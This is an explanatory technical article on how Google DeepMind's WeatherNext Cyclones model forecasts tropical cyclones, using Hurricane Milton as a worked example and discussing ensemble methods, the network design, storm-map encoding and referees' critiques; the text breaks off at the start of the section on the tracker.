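# How Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones model generates its forecasts

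## Cyclone forecasts and physics-based ensembles

WeatherNext Cyclones (WN-C) is an artificial-intelligence model that forecasts tropical cyclones, known as hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. Google DeepMind and Google Research built it, working with the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere in Colorado and the UK Met Office. WN-C starts from the state of the global atmosphere at one moment and computes how the weather, including any cyclones, could develop over the next 15 days. It repeats this many times, producing a different scenario each time. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), WN-C produced 50 scenarios at a time in the 2025 season and now produces 1,000. Google has published the model's forecasts live since June 2025, and it released the code and the trained model in August 2026.

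WN-C learned from records of past weather and storms. Most of the models that forecasters used before it, and still use alongside it, compute the weather from the laws of physics. WN-C depends on one of these physics-based systems for its starting point.

### What a cyclone forecast states

The track is the path of the storm's centre. The National Hurricane Center's *Glossary of NHC Terms* defines intensity as the highest one-minute average wind anywhere in the cyclone, 10 metres above the surface. The system counts as a tropical storm at 34 knots (63 km/h) and as a hurricane at 64 knots (119 km/h).

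Neither number shows how strong the wind will be in a town 150 km from the centre, so forecasts also give wind radii, which measure how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend from the centre. Because storms are lopsided, each threshold has a separate radius for the north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west quadrants, making twelve in all. Alet, Andersson and colleagues report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that WN-C predicts all twelve, along with the minimum pressure and the distance from the centre to the strongest wind.

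The outermost radius is important for timing warnings. The NHC issues a hurricane watch 48 hours, and a hurricane warning 36 hours, before it expects winds of tropical-storm force (34 knots), because preparations become difficult once those winds arrive. They can reach a coast long before the storm's centre does. If a storm approaches at 10 knots and its 34-knot winds extend 50 nautical miles further than forecast, those winds arrive five hours early, even if the track forecast was perfect.

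Some storms also intensify rapidly, which the NHC defines as a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. At that rate, a storm with 60-knot winds, still below hurricane strength, would be a Category 2 hurricane a day later. If this happens close to shore, people who prepared for a tropical storm have little time to change their plans. Because rapid intensification is uncommon and hard to time, a useful forecast gives the probability that it will happen.

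The main users of these forecasts are forecasters at warning centres and, through them, emergency services. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) covers the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Its forecasters compare many models and then write their own forecast, which on average has smaller errors than any individual model, according to the centre's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. A forecast cycle that starts at 12:00 universal time ends with the official forecast at 15:00, but the main US global model does not finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore take the 06:00 run and shift it so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and strength at 12:00. The six hours are the forecast's lead time, which is the time between the start of a run and the moment being forecast.

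### How a physics model works

To start a forecast, a physics model needs the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid of the atmosphere. Satellites, aircraft, balloons and buoys measure only some quantities in some places, each with some error. Weather centres therefore combine these observations with a short forecast from the previous run, which covers every grid point but also has errors. This process, called data assimilation, produces an analysis, which is a gridded best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment.

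The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gives a compact version of the calculation in ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual of its forecasting system. The centre looks for the correction δx to the short forecast that makes this quantity as small as possible:

J(δx) = ½ δxᵀ B⁻¹ δx + ½ (H δx − d)ᵀ R⁻¹ (H δx − d)

The left-hand term penalises large departures from the short forecast, and B describes how large that forecast's errors usually are. The right-hand term penalises disagreement with the observations. In that term, d is the gap between the observations and the short forecast, H converts a change on the grid into a change in what the instruments would measure, and R describes the instruments' errors. For a single number, the formula reduces to a weighted average. If the short forecast puts the pressure at 1,000 hPa with a typical error of 2 hPa, and a buoy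 with a typical error of 1 hPa reads 994 hPa, the analysis is 995.2 hPa, much closer to the buoy's reading. ECMWF's operational method also accounts for when each observation was made within a window of several hours.

WN-C starts from ECMWF's analyses rather than doing any of this itself. In the peer-review file of Alet (2026), *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, one referee argued that this limitation rules out describing WN-C as an end-to-end system.

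The physics model starts from the analysis and calculates the forecast in short time steps. At each grid point, it uses equations for the motion of air and the transport of heat and moisture to calculate how fast each quantity is changing, then moves everything ahead by one step. It then repeats the calculation from the new state. The steps have to be short because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves cross too much of a grid cell in one step. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade to Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS)* (2024) describes a cut in the time step from 90 to 72 seconds in one version of HAFS, a US hurricane model. At 72 seconds, a forecast of just over five days takes 6,300 steps.

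Many weather processes are smaller than a single grid cell. A thunderstorm updraught may be a few kilometres wide, and turbulence near the sea surface is far smaller. Models represent these processes with approximate formulas, called parametrizations, that estimate their net effect on the cell from its average conditions. HAFS uses them for convection (the rising of warm, moist air), turbulence in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and the way overlapping clouds block radiation. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade to Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS) to version 2.1* (2025) describes revisions to all three. These formulas are a steady source of error, which is a particular problem for cyclones because convection and the exchange of heat with the sea power the storm.

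### Why ECMWF runs 50 forecasts at once

Both the analysis and the approximations are slightly wrong, and the errors grow. Early in a forecast they grow fairly regularly, and some patterns of error grow much faster than others. Later the errors interact and distort each other. Eventually the range of possible outcomes is as wide as the ordinary range of weather, and the forecast has no value. Cyclones are sensitive to small differences throughout the forecast. A single run gives one track and one intensity, with no indication of how far off either might be.

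The standard remedy is an ensemble, a set of forecasts, called members, that cover the same period but start from slightly different states or use slightly different physics. ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed "control". Its forecasts start at midnight and noon and run for up to 15 days. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, a guide for users, warns that each perturbed member is on average less accurate than the control. This is by design, because ECMWF moves those members away from its best estimate. They are useful because of the spread between them. If 10 of the 50 predict hurricane-force winds in a city, the estimated chance is 20 per cent.

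That reading holds only if the members differ from each other about as much as forecasts differ from reality. To achieve this, ECMWF varies the starting state in two ways. First, it repeats the data assimilation 50 times, each time adding random noise to the observations in proportion to their known errors, which produces 50 slightly different analyses. Second, it adds perturbations designed to grow, because its experiments indicate that the analyses do not yet capture every source of error.

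The case for designing them rests on a mismatch of numbers. The state of ECMWF's model consists of around a billion values, so an error can point in a billion directions, and 50 members can test very few of them. Perturbations drawn at random could miss the few directions in which the atmosphere is unstable that day. The members would then stay close together, and a forecaster would mistake their agreement for certainty. ECMWF instead computes singular vectors, the small changes x to the starting state that maximise the ratio

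‖Mx‖² / ‖x‖²

where M carries the change forward 48 hours and the double bars measure its size as energy. A large ratio means that a tiny initial error becomes a large one within two days. ECMWF finds the 50 fastest-growing patterns for the middle and high latitudes of each hemisphere and five for each of up to six tropical areas, and gives every member its own random mixture of them. In effect the repeated assimilations sample errors that have grown already, while the singular vectors sample those likely to dominate from about the second day.

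The members also differ in their physics. Since November 2024, ECMWF has randomly varied 27 uncertain elements of the approximate formulas for processes such as convection, cloud, radiation and the exchanges between air and surface. The variations change gradually across the map and over time, on scales of 1,000 km and three days for one component and 3,000 km and 30 days for another. One member might therefore have slightly stronger convection over the Caribbean than another for several days.

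WN-C also produces an ensemble, but by a different mechanism: it makes random changes inside the network itself.

### Steering the storm and resolving its core

According to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), global physics models have traditionally been best at forecasting a cyclone's track, while forecasting its intensity has required regional models with a finer grid. Large-scale winds carry a cyclone along, and they depend on weather systems thousands of kilometres away, so a good track forecast needs a model of the whole globe. A finer grid helps with intensity because that depends on what happens in the storm's compact core, above all in the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms that surrounds the calm eye and usually has the strongest winds.

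ENS has a grid spacing of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels. An eye 30 km across spans about three of its cells. Each cell holds an average over its area, so the narrow band of strongest wind is mixed with the weaker wind on either side, and the peak comes out too low. Alet and colleagues cite this bias as one reason standard global models have had very little skill at forecasting intensity. Forecasters have adjusted to this weakness, and PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* (2025) notes that the NHC typically leaves two of the best global models for track, ECMWF's and the American one, out of its intensity forecasts.

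HAFS, the Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System, is the main US system for addressing this problem. It entered operation on 27 June 2023, according to *Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program*, a page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). HAFS places a fine grid inside a coarser one and moves it with the storm. Its two versions are HAFS-A, with a spacing of 5.4 km in the outer grid and 1.8 km in the inner one, and HAFS-B, with 6 km and 2 km. At 1.8 km, the same 30 km eye spans about 17 cells. The inner grid is fine enough for the model to compute thunderstorms directly, and the NHC's list of models shows that the convection formula is switched off there. HAFS is also coupled to an ocean model because a storm's heat supply depends on the water beneath it.

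| System | Area | Grid spacing | Forecasts per run | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | Globe | 9 km | 50, plus control | 15 days |
| HAFS-A | Around a storm | 5.4 km, inner grid 1.8 km | 1 | 126 hours |
| HAFS-B | Around a storm | 6 km, inner grid 2 km | 1 | 126 hours |
| WN-C | Globe | 28 km | 50 or 1,000 | 15 days |

Running 50 global forecasts on the HAFS grid would take too much computing power. Going from 9 km to 1.8 km makes the spacing five times finer in each horizontal direction, which means 25 times as many columns of air, and the time step has to shrink by about the same factor of five. Each member would therefore need roughly 125 times the computation. Even one regional forecast takes substantial computing power. HWRF, an older US hurricane model, took 91 computer nodes and 98 minutes, according to slides from NOAA (2023).

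A referee of the WN-C paper argued that, with a given amount of computing, weather centres usually have to choose between finer resolution and more ensemble members. The paper's first draft had described the difficulty as a trade-off between large-scale circulation and fine-scale processes in the core, but the referee objected that a forecast needs both. The referee's account seems better, and ECMWF's choices are consistent with it. ENS had a grid spacing of about 18 km in 2019 (Lang, 2019, *ECMWF Ensemble Forecasts*), and in June 2023 ECMWF halved the spacing without adding members. In the same month it doubled the perturbed members of its separate 46-day ensemble from 50 to 100, which was feasible because that ensemble runs on a grid of roughly 36 km.

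The number of ensemble members matters most for rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1 per cent chance of some extreme development, a 50-member ensemble will contain no example of it about 60 per cent of the time, even if every member is realistic. HAFS produces one forecast per run, so it describes a single outcome in detail but gives no probability.

The NHC still relies on different kinds of models for track and intensity in its consensus forecasts, which average several models. In its June 2026 list, the standard track consensus includes the ECMWF and UK global models and the mean of the American global ensemble. The standard intensity consensus uses regional and statistical models but no global physics model. A weighted version includes the American global model but gives the regional models double weight. Google DeepMind's ensemble is the only global model in both standard averages, although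 its grid is three times as coarse as that of ENS and a 30 km eye fills about one grid cell.

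## One scenario from start to finish, with Hurricane Milton as the example

Google DeepMind uses Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida's west coast in October 2024, to explain how WN-C works. The figure in its announcement shows one ensemble member over four days, with circles along the track marking the extent of the wind, next to maps of wind probability from the full ensemble. The member starts at 00:00 UTC on 7 October, about three days before landfall.

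### What Milton did

At that hour Milton was a 75-knot hurricane in the south-western Gulf of Mexico. *Hurricane Milton*, the National Hurricane Center's report on the storm (Beven, Alaka and Fritz, 2025), reconstructs its path and strength from aircraft, satellite and surface measurements. WN-C produces output every six hours, and the table gives Milton's observed state at some of those times.

| Forecast step | Time (UTC) | Maximum wind | Central pressure | Centre |
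|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 Oct, 00:00 | 75 kt | 981 hPa | 22.5°N, 93.4°W |
| 1 | 7 Oct, 06:00 | 90 kt | 972 hPa | 22.1°N, 92.9°W |
| 2 | 7 Oct, 12:00 | 120 kt | 943 hPa | 21.8°N, 92.2°W |
| 3 | 7 Oct, 18:00 | 150 kt | 908 hPa | 21.7°N, 91.3°W |
| 4 | 8 Oct, 00:00 | 145 kt | 902 hPa | 21.8°N, 90.4°W |
| 6 | 8 Oct, 12:00 | 125 kt | 929 hPa | 22.5°N, 88.8°W |
| 8 | 9 Oct, 00:00 | 140 kt | 908 hPa | 23.0°N, 86.9°W |
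| 11 | 9 Oct, 18:00 | 115 kt | 945 hPa | 26.3°N, 84.0°W |
| 12 | 10 Oct, 00:00 | 105 kt | 956 hPa | 27.3°N, 82.7°W |
| 13 | 10 Oct, 06:00 | 70 kt | 975 hPa | 28.1°N, 81.3°W |

Milton's wind doubled within the first three steps, rising by 75 knots in 18 hours, far above the threshold for rapid intensification. It peaked at 155 knots at 20:00 on 7 October, between the third and fourth steps, so even a perfect ensemble member would have shown no more than 150 knots. Beven and colleagues consider the peak value unusually uncertain because the peak occurred between two aircraft missions. The storm then weakened while a new eyewall replaced the old one, recovered, and on 9 October ran into strong wind shear, a change of wind with height that disrupts a cyclone's structure. Its centre crossed the coast at Siesta Key, near Sarasota, at 00:30 on 10 October, 72.5 hours after the start of the forecast,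 with winds of about 100 knots.

Milton was difficult to forecast. A front and a second low over the north-eastern Gulf stopped its northward drift and sent it east, an unusual track for that region. The official forecasts pointed to the Sarasota and Tampa Bay area throughout, but some took the storm too far north on the way, possibly because the models underestimated the second low's influence. The official intensity forecasts had much larger errors than usual. According to Beven and colleagues, none of the intensity models did well, although the regional hurricane models were generally more accurate than the official forecast up to three days ahead.

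The WN-C member is harder to compare. One referee, in the paper's *Peer Review File*, described the figure as a landfall forecast of about 66 hours and asked for Milton's observed track on the same maps. The authors declined, saying that the figure is a schematic of the model's output and that they test accuracy elsewhere on two years of storms. If the member's storm reached the coast at 66 hours, it arrived about one step early, when the real Milton was still about 185 km from Siesta Key. That would be a good three-day forecast, but the authors picked this member for illustration, so it doesn't show how the model usually performs.

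The same referee suggested showing the ensemble mean, which tends to be more accurate than any one member. This example still shows a single member because averaging many atmospheres produces a smoothed state that the network never outputs. A single member is not enough for a user who needs to know about Tampa Bay. Beven and colleagues estimate that a landfall less than 30 nautical miles (about 55 km, or two cells of WN-C's grid) further north would have sent a significant storm surge into the bay.

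### Two snapshots of the atmosphere

The member begins with two ECMWF analyses, for 18:00 UTC on 6 October and 00:00 UTC on 7 October. Each covers the globe on a 0.25-degree grid with 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 points per row, or 1,038,240 points in total. Alet and colleagues list what the network receives and predicts at each point.

| Group | Contents | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
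| Upper air, at 13 levels | Geopotential, temperature, humidity, east-west wind, north-south wind, vertical velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Surface | Temperature at 2 m, two wind components at 10 m, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Precipitation | Total over six hours | No | Yes |
| Storm properties | Position, maximum wind, minimum pressure, radius of strongest wind, twelve wind radii | No | Yes |
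| Fixed geography | Surface height, land or sea, latitude, longitude | Yes | No |
| Clock | Local time of day, time of year | Yes | No |

The 13 levels are surfaces of constant pressure, from 1,000 hPa near the ground to 50 hPa in the stratosphere. Each surface rises and sinks with the weather, and the geopotential measures its height (strictly, the energy needed to lift a kilogram of air to it). A deep low-pressure system like Milton appears in these maps as a dent in the lower surfaces.

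The network predicts precipitation but doesn't receive it as an input, because precipitation is a total that builds up over time, and that total is always zero in the operational analyses, which are the zero-hour step of a forecast. Sea surface temperature is the only information about the ocean that the network receives. It has gaps over land, which Alet and colleagues fill with the lowest sea temperature in their data.

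The difference between the two snapshots shows how fast conditions are changing. Between the two analyses, Milton's centre moved 0.7 degrees east, about 72 km or nearly three cells of the 28 km grid, and its wind rose from 70 to 75 knots. The network receives these changes only through their effects on the grid's pressure, wind, temperature and humidity values, not as separate numbers.

The size of a predicted state follows from the table. Six variables at 13 levels make 78 maps, and the six surface variables, with precipitation, bring the total to 84:

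84 × 1,038,240 = 87,212,160

One predicted state of the atmosphere therefore consists of about 87 million numbers. The input is about twice as large. It contains 83 maps from each of two analyses, or 172 million numbers, plus data on geography and time. Only about 400 grid points, or 0.04 per cent of the grid, lie within 300 km of Milton's centre.

In addition to the 84 weather maps, the network produces maps that describe cyclones. One shows the probability that a cyclone exists at each point, and the others show the cyclone's properties if there is one. A separate tracker converts these maps into a list of positions and values.

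### One pass through the network

A single pass through the network turns the two snapshots into the state six hours later. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the design for an earlier version of the model that predicted only weather. The design comes, with small changes, from GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous ensemble model. An encoder transfers the information from the grid to a coarser mesh, a processor works on the mesh, and a decoder returns the result to the grid.

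The mesh avoids a defect of the latitude-longitude grid, whose points crowd together near the poles. In the row next to the pole, neighbouring points are only about 120 metres apart, against 28 km at the equator. To get an even spacing, the designers start from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, and divide every triangle into four smaller ones, pushing the new corners out onto the sphere. After six rounds there are 81,920 triangles, and the number of corners is

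10 × 4⁶ + 2 = 40,962

These corners are the mesh's nodes. They are roughly 120 km apart, so each one represents about 25 grid points on average and about 17 at Milton's latitude. The 300 km circle around Milton contains only about 23 nodes.

**Encoder.** The software first rescales every variable to a comparable range, since a pressure in pascals is a far larger number than a humidity. Each mesh node then collects information from the grid points within a certain distance. For each link between a grid point and a node, a small neural network converts the grid point's values and four numbers describing the link into a message. The node then combines the messages it receives. In *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a conversion of Google's released model to another software library, the developer kashif counts about 1.6 million such links, or 39 per node. In GenCast, the message also depended on the receiving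 node. Alet and colleagues found that removing this dependence substantially reduced computing and memory use with no loss of accuracy.

After this stage, each node holds 768 numbers, called the network's width. These numbers have no fixed physical meaning. Training determines what they represent, and in some combination they have to capture whatever about the local weather helps predict the next six hours. The whole mesh holds 31 million numbers, less than a fifth as many as in the input.

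**Processor.** The next 24 layers update these numbers, using a method called a transformer, which is also the basis of language models. In each layer a node draws on its surroundings through attention, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the content of the nodes. In the standard form, every node i computes three lists of numbers from its current values: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then receives

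Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where j and m run over the nodes within reach and d is the length of the lists. A node whose key matches the query closely gets a large weight. The network makes this calculation six times in parallel in every layer, with six sets of queries, keys and values, so that one set can respond to (say) the upper-level wind and another to moisture. Each of these six "heads" works with 128 numbers, which together make up the width of 768. A small network then processes each node's result separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and reducing it to 768 again.

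A node can reach others up to 32 links away, according to kashif. This range covers at least 3,500 km in every direction and includes about 3,000 nodes. For Milton, the front and the second low over the north-eastern Gulf were well within this range, so the first layer could combine them with the state of the storm. Opposite points of the globe are about 192 links apart, so six layers are enough for information to cross the planet.

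In the **decoder**, each grid point receives messages from the three corners of the mesh triangle that contains it. With about a million grid points, this gives the 3.1 million mesh-to-grid links that kashif counts. A small final network converts the result into the 84 weather values and the storm values at that point. For variables that were also inputs, the network in effect predicts a change, which the software adds to the most recent state.

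Passing data through a coarser mesh causes small errors in the model's maps. Alet and colleagues found faint honeycomb patterns matching the layout of the mesh in some of the 2025 model's maps, most visibly in upper-atmosphere humidity. Some smoother fields also show slightly too much detail at wavelengths of around 100 km. These errors are tiny compared with the main weather patterns, but a cyclone's inner region is also about 100 km across, so fine detail there calls for some caution.

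The network has about 180 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; kashif gives the count for the released WN-C as 183.8 million. GenCast has 57 million, with a width of 512 and 16 layers. Most of WN-C's parameters must be in the processor, because a standard transformer layer 768 wide has 4 × 768² parameters for attention and 2 × 768 × 3,072 for the small network after it. That makes 7.1 million per layer, or 170 million in 24 layers. A sister model, which kashif describes in *WeatherNext 2*, has the same mesh and the same number of parameters, and also predicts the wind at 100 metres. Google trained four separate copies of WN-C, and each member uses one copy from its first step to its last.

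The Milton member starts at 00:00 UTC on 7 October 2024, and kashif checked the conversion on a single six-hour step from that same time. The baseline was persistence, the assumption that nothing changes in six hours. The error over the globe for sea-level pressure was 0.47 hPa, against 2.6 hPa for persistence. For temperature at 2 metres it was 0.8 °C against 2.6 °C, and for the height of the 500 hPa surface it was about 2.6 metres against 23. The improvement was much smaller for humidity at 850 hPa, where the error was about half that of persistence.

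A single step captures most of the change in the large-scale weather, but these numbers don't measure forecasting skill. kashif used the version of the model trained on data through the end of 2024, which included this day, and he presents the result only as a check that the conversion works. The numbers are also global averages, which give little weight to a hurricane. The real Milton's central pressure fell by 9 hPa in those six hours, but only at a handful of the million grid points.

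### Sixty steps make 15 days

The first step gives the predicted state at 06:00 on 7 October. For the second step, the software drops the older snapshot, adds the new prediction and resets the clock. The input is now the analysis for 00:00 and the prediction for 06:00, and the output is the predicted state at 12:00. From the third step on, both input snapshots are predictions, and no observed weather enters the calculation again. The full 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps.

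The Milton forecast would therefore end at 00:00 on 22 October. Milton stopped being a tropical cyclone on 10 October and had dissipated by 00:00 on 12 October, the time of the twentieth step and a third of the way through the forecast. In the remaining steps, the model continues to predict the world's weather, including any new cyclones. A complete scenario contains about 5.2 billion weather values, and Alet and colleagues report that generating one takes about a minute on one of Google's specialised processors.

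WN-C takes 21 steps to cover the five and a quarter days that HAFS forecasts, while HAFS, a physics model, takes 6,300. WN-C can use six-hour steps because it has learned the relation between states six hours apart directly from examples. As a result, its output doesn't describe what happens between steps, such as Milton's peak at 20:00.

In mathematical terms, the model draws a sample from a probability distribution over whole sequences of weather. If Xₜ is the state of the atmosphere at step t, with X₀ the latest analysis and X₋₁ the one before, Alet and colleagues write this distribution as a product:

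p(X₁, …, X₆₀ | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × p(X₆₀ | X₅₉, X₅₈)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of an entire 15-day sequence, given the two analyses. The right side is the product of 60 factors, each of which is the probability of one state given the two states before it.

Suppose the first factor gives a 70 per cent chance that Milton stays on a southerly course for six hours, and the second gives an 80 per cent chance that it stays on that course for the next six if it has done so already. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. WN-C draws one possible X₁, then one possible X₂ given that X₁, and so on to the end of the scenario, without ever multiplying the probabilities. Each pass also receives new random numbers, so the draws differ. If each step draws from the right distribution, about 56 out of 100 scenarios will have Milton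 on the southerly course after 12 hours.

This factorisation assumes that two snapshots contain everything about the past that is relevant to the next six hours. This is not strictly true, because the analyses leave out small-scale processes and the water below the sea surface, and an older state might contain information about them. The model uses random numbers partly to represent what the snapshots omit.

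The other risk is that errors build up, since each prediction is the basis for the next. A slightly unrealistic state is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to it with a still less realistic one. This happened with one of the copies that Alet and colleagues trained for the 2025 model. It produced a number of unstable forecasts in tests on the weather of 2022, so they discarded it and trained a replacement. A referee of the WN-C paper raised the same concern about long rollouts. The WN-C team replied in the *Peer Review File* that the model was consistently stable over 15 days and that they had not studied longer periods.

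### The storm outputs do not feed back

When the software prepares the input for the next step, it discards the precipitation and all the storm maps. Each pass draws from p(Xₜ, Cₜ | Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₂), where Cₜ stands for the storm properties at step t. The earlier storm properties, Cₜ₋₁, are not an input. The weather determines the storm outputs, which do not affect the weather or later storm outputs.

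At 18:00 on 7 October, the real Milton reached 150 knots. Even if the member's storm output matches that exactly, the network doesn't receive the number at the next step. It receives the coarse weather maps for 12:00 and 18:00, in which the winds around Milton are weaker, and has to infer the storm's strength again from those. The storm output and the weather maps can therefore show different intensities for the same storm, by design. A conventional tracker reads the highest wind off the weather map, so its estimate is biased low too. WN-C instead estimates the maximum wind from all the weather variables together, after training on records of actual storms.

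One referee objected that the paper claimed too much for this arrangement. Without feedback from the storm to the larger circulation, the referee argued, WN-C is a global weather model with a diagnostic module that estimates a storm's properties from the surrounding weather. In a fully coupled simulation, the storm's core would also affect the larger circulation. The referee asked the authors to avoid implying that the model computes the dynamics of the core, and to explain why they trained the weather and storm parts together, since a good weather model followed by a separate storm model might do just as well.

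The authors accepted the description and defended the joint training. They replied that the historical record contains fewer than 5,000 storms, while the weather data amount to terabytes. A separate storm model would have to learn from those few storms alone, but a joint network can apply what it has learned about the atmosphere in general. They also expected the storm records to improve the weather forecast around cyclones.

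They added two experiments in support. In the first, joint training reduced intensity errors substantially compared with a weather model and a conventional tracker. In the second, they ignored the storm outputs and ran the conventional tracker on the weather maps of both models, and the jointly trained model still placed cyclones more accurately. The second result is more informative, because the storm records can only have had this effect by changing the weather forecast itself. The size of the improvement is less clear, since they say in one reply that joint training "significantly reduces position error" and in another that it "slightly improves" the tracks.

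This answers the question about training, but it does not make the forecast a coupled simulation, and the referee's description of the forecast loop is still correct. The limitation may be less serious in practice than it sounds. The weather maps contain their own coarse version of Milton, a low-pressure system with rotating winds, which interacts with the front, the second low and the westerlies from one step to the next. The extra detail in the storm outputs, such as a core wind of 150 knots where the map shows much less, cannot affect the surroundings. This also has an advantage, because errors in the storm outputs do not carry over into the next step.

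The referee also worried that a storm's strength could jump from one step to the next, because the storm properties at each step do not depend on the previous ones. The authors said they left out this link because, in live use, the previous properties would have to come from real-time reports. The errors in these reports differ from those in the carefully revised archive used for training, and this mismatch could make the model less reliable. They also argued that the weather changes smoothly and that the tracker only joins positions that are close together.

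The evidence that the result is smooth enough is indirect. Erratic jumps in wind speed would produce many false alarms for rapid intensification, but the researchers did not find many, and forecasters who used the model live had not complained of discontinuities. The researchers conceded that they could not rule out minor inconsistencies. In the revised paper, they dropped the claim about simulating the storm's core and wrote instead that the model infers a cyclone's properties from the large-scale atmosphere.

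## From storm records to maps and back to tracks

At each step the network produces maps with a value at each of 1,038,240 grid points, but the storm records it has to learn from are short tables. IBTrACS, the international archive of past cyclones, has one row per storm every six hours. Milton's record has 14 rows from 00:00 on 7 October to 06:00 on 10 October 2024. A complete row contains 17 numbers (latitude, longitude, maximum wind, central pressure, radius of strongest wind and twelve wind radii), so the 14 rows contain 238 numbers. Over the same period the model generates more than a billion weather values.

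Alet and colleagues converted the tables to maps before training, so that the network could learn about storms much as it learns about temperature or pressure. In a forecast, a separate program, the tracker, turns the predicted storm maps back into a table. In the *Peer Review File*, the authors call the conversion to maps one of their main algorithmic contributions.

### Turning a storm record into maps

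One map shows where cyclones are. A network would learn little from a map with a 1 at the grid point nearest the storm's centre and a 0 everywhere else, because a prediction one cell off would count as just as wrong as one in another ocean.

The researchers instead place a smooth bump on the map, with a height of 1 at the recorded centre. The standard formula for a bump of this kind, a Gaussian, is

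E = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance from the centre and ℓ sets the width. WN-C uses a length of 120 km, and the calculations below assume that this is ℓ. If the network draws the right bump but puts it 28 km (one grid cell) away from the true position, about 9 per cent of it fails to overlap with the target. At two cells the mismatch is 18 per cent, and at ten cells 76 per cent. The network therefore gets a graded signal about how far off it is, as well as a signal about whether there is a storm at all.

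The values on this map are called existence probabilities, but they are better read as scores for how close each point is to a storm centre. They are not quite probabilities in the everyday sense, because the map made from Milton's record has a value of 0.61 at a point 120 km from the centre, even though Milton's position is not in doubt. The chance that a storm will exist at all comes from counting ensemble members.

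The 120 km radius is a compromise. The circle around a storm has to be several grid cells wide to give a reliable training signal, and at Milton's latitude it is about nine cells across. It also has to be small enough that circles around neighbouring storms don't overlap. The authors say that simultaneous cyclones in the historical record have always been more than 240 km apart, though elsewhere in their replies they allow for rare exceptions, when two cyclones circle each other. The radius was also inspired by the discs that ECMWF and the NHC use to check wind-probability forecasts.

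One referee considered the 120 km length central to many of the paper's results and asked the authors to test other values. The authors replied that this would require expensive retraining and instead offered two comparisons of different trackers. Both comparisons use 120 km, so nobody outside the team can say how much the accuracy depends on the length.

Each of the remaining maps contains one storm property and is blank except near a recorded centre. All the storms active at a given time share the same set of maps. The value at a grid point is the one a cyclone would have if its centre were there. kashif lists 16 storm maps in the released model.

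| Map | Number |
|---|---|
| Existence of a cyclone | 1 |
| Maximum sustained wind | 1 |
| Minimum central pressure | 1 |
| Radius of strongest wind | 1 |
| Radius of 34-knot winds, one per quadrant | 4 |
| Radius of 50-knot winds, one per quadrant | 4 |
| Radius of 64-knot winds, one per quadrant | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Alet and colleagues also list a second wind speed, which combines the estimates of several other agencies, among the training data. They do not evaluate it.

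The twelve radii are the only information about the storm's shape in these maps. The team told a referee that the continuous wind footprint in the paper's illustration of Milton is only a drawing, and that the network works with twelve separate, mostly empty maps.

Many wind radii are missing from the archive, partly because some forecasters leave the entry empty when they mean zero. The storm's maximum wind often shows when a missing radius must be zero. A storm with 54-knot winds has no 64-knot winds anywhere, so its four 64-knot radii must be zero. The authors filled in these zeros before training. (Their reply gets this example wrong by setting the 34-knot and 50-knot radii to zero.) When a storm is well above all three thresholds, as Milton was at its peak, the maximum wind can't show whether a missing radius is zero. The radius then stays missing, which affects about 1 to 2 per cent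 of the radii.

### Why the blanks matter

During training, the software compares the network's output with a property map only where that map has a value. Elsewhere the network still produces numbers, such as a maximum wind for a cyclone in the middle of the Sahara, but the tracker ignores them because the existence map shows no storm there.

This arrangement would be difficult in GenCast, which starts from a noisy version of the maps it is trying to predict and removes the noise in repeated passes. The target maps, with noise added, are therefore also an input, and a network cannot calculate with blanks. If the designers filled the blanks with a placeholder value, the network could find the storm during training by looking for the patch without placeholders, and would not have to learn anything about the weather. The authors think careful tuning or a modified design could solve this. WN-C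 avoids the problem because it never receives the storm maps as an input.

### Milton's record as a set of maps

At 18:00 on 7 October 2024, Milton's centre was at 21.7°N, 91.3°W. Its maximum wind was 150 knots and its central pressure was 908 hPa. The centre was inside a grid cell with corners at 21.5° and 21.75°N and at 91.25° and 91.5°W. The nearest corner was about 8 km to the north-east.

The table shows the values that the conversion produces from this row at different distances from the centre, assuming that the recorded wind and pressure apply throughout the 120 km circle. The circle contains about 60 grid points.

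| Distance from centre | Existence | Maximum wind | Central pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 1.00 | 150 kt | 908 hPa |
| 60 km | 0.88 | 150 kt | 908 hPa |
| 120 km | 0.61 | 150 kt | 908 hPa |
| 186 km | 0.30 | blank | blank |
| 360 km | 0.01 | blank | blank |

One row of the archive has become 16 maps, but Milton's part of each property map covers only 0.006 per cent of the grid points. The value of 150 knots at a point 100 km from the centre means that a cyclone centred there, in that weather, would count as a 150-knot storm, not that the wind there was 150 knots. The wind radii describe the wind that a town would experience.

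### How the tracker follows a storm

In a forecast, the conversion runs from maps back to tracks. The network produces 16 storm maps for every six-hour step, and the tracker finds the storm in them and records its position and properties.

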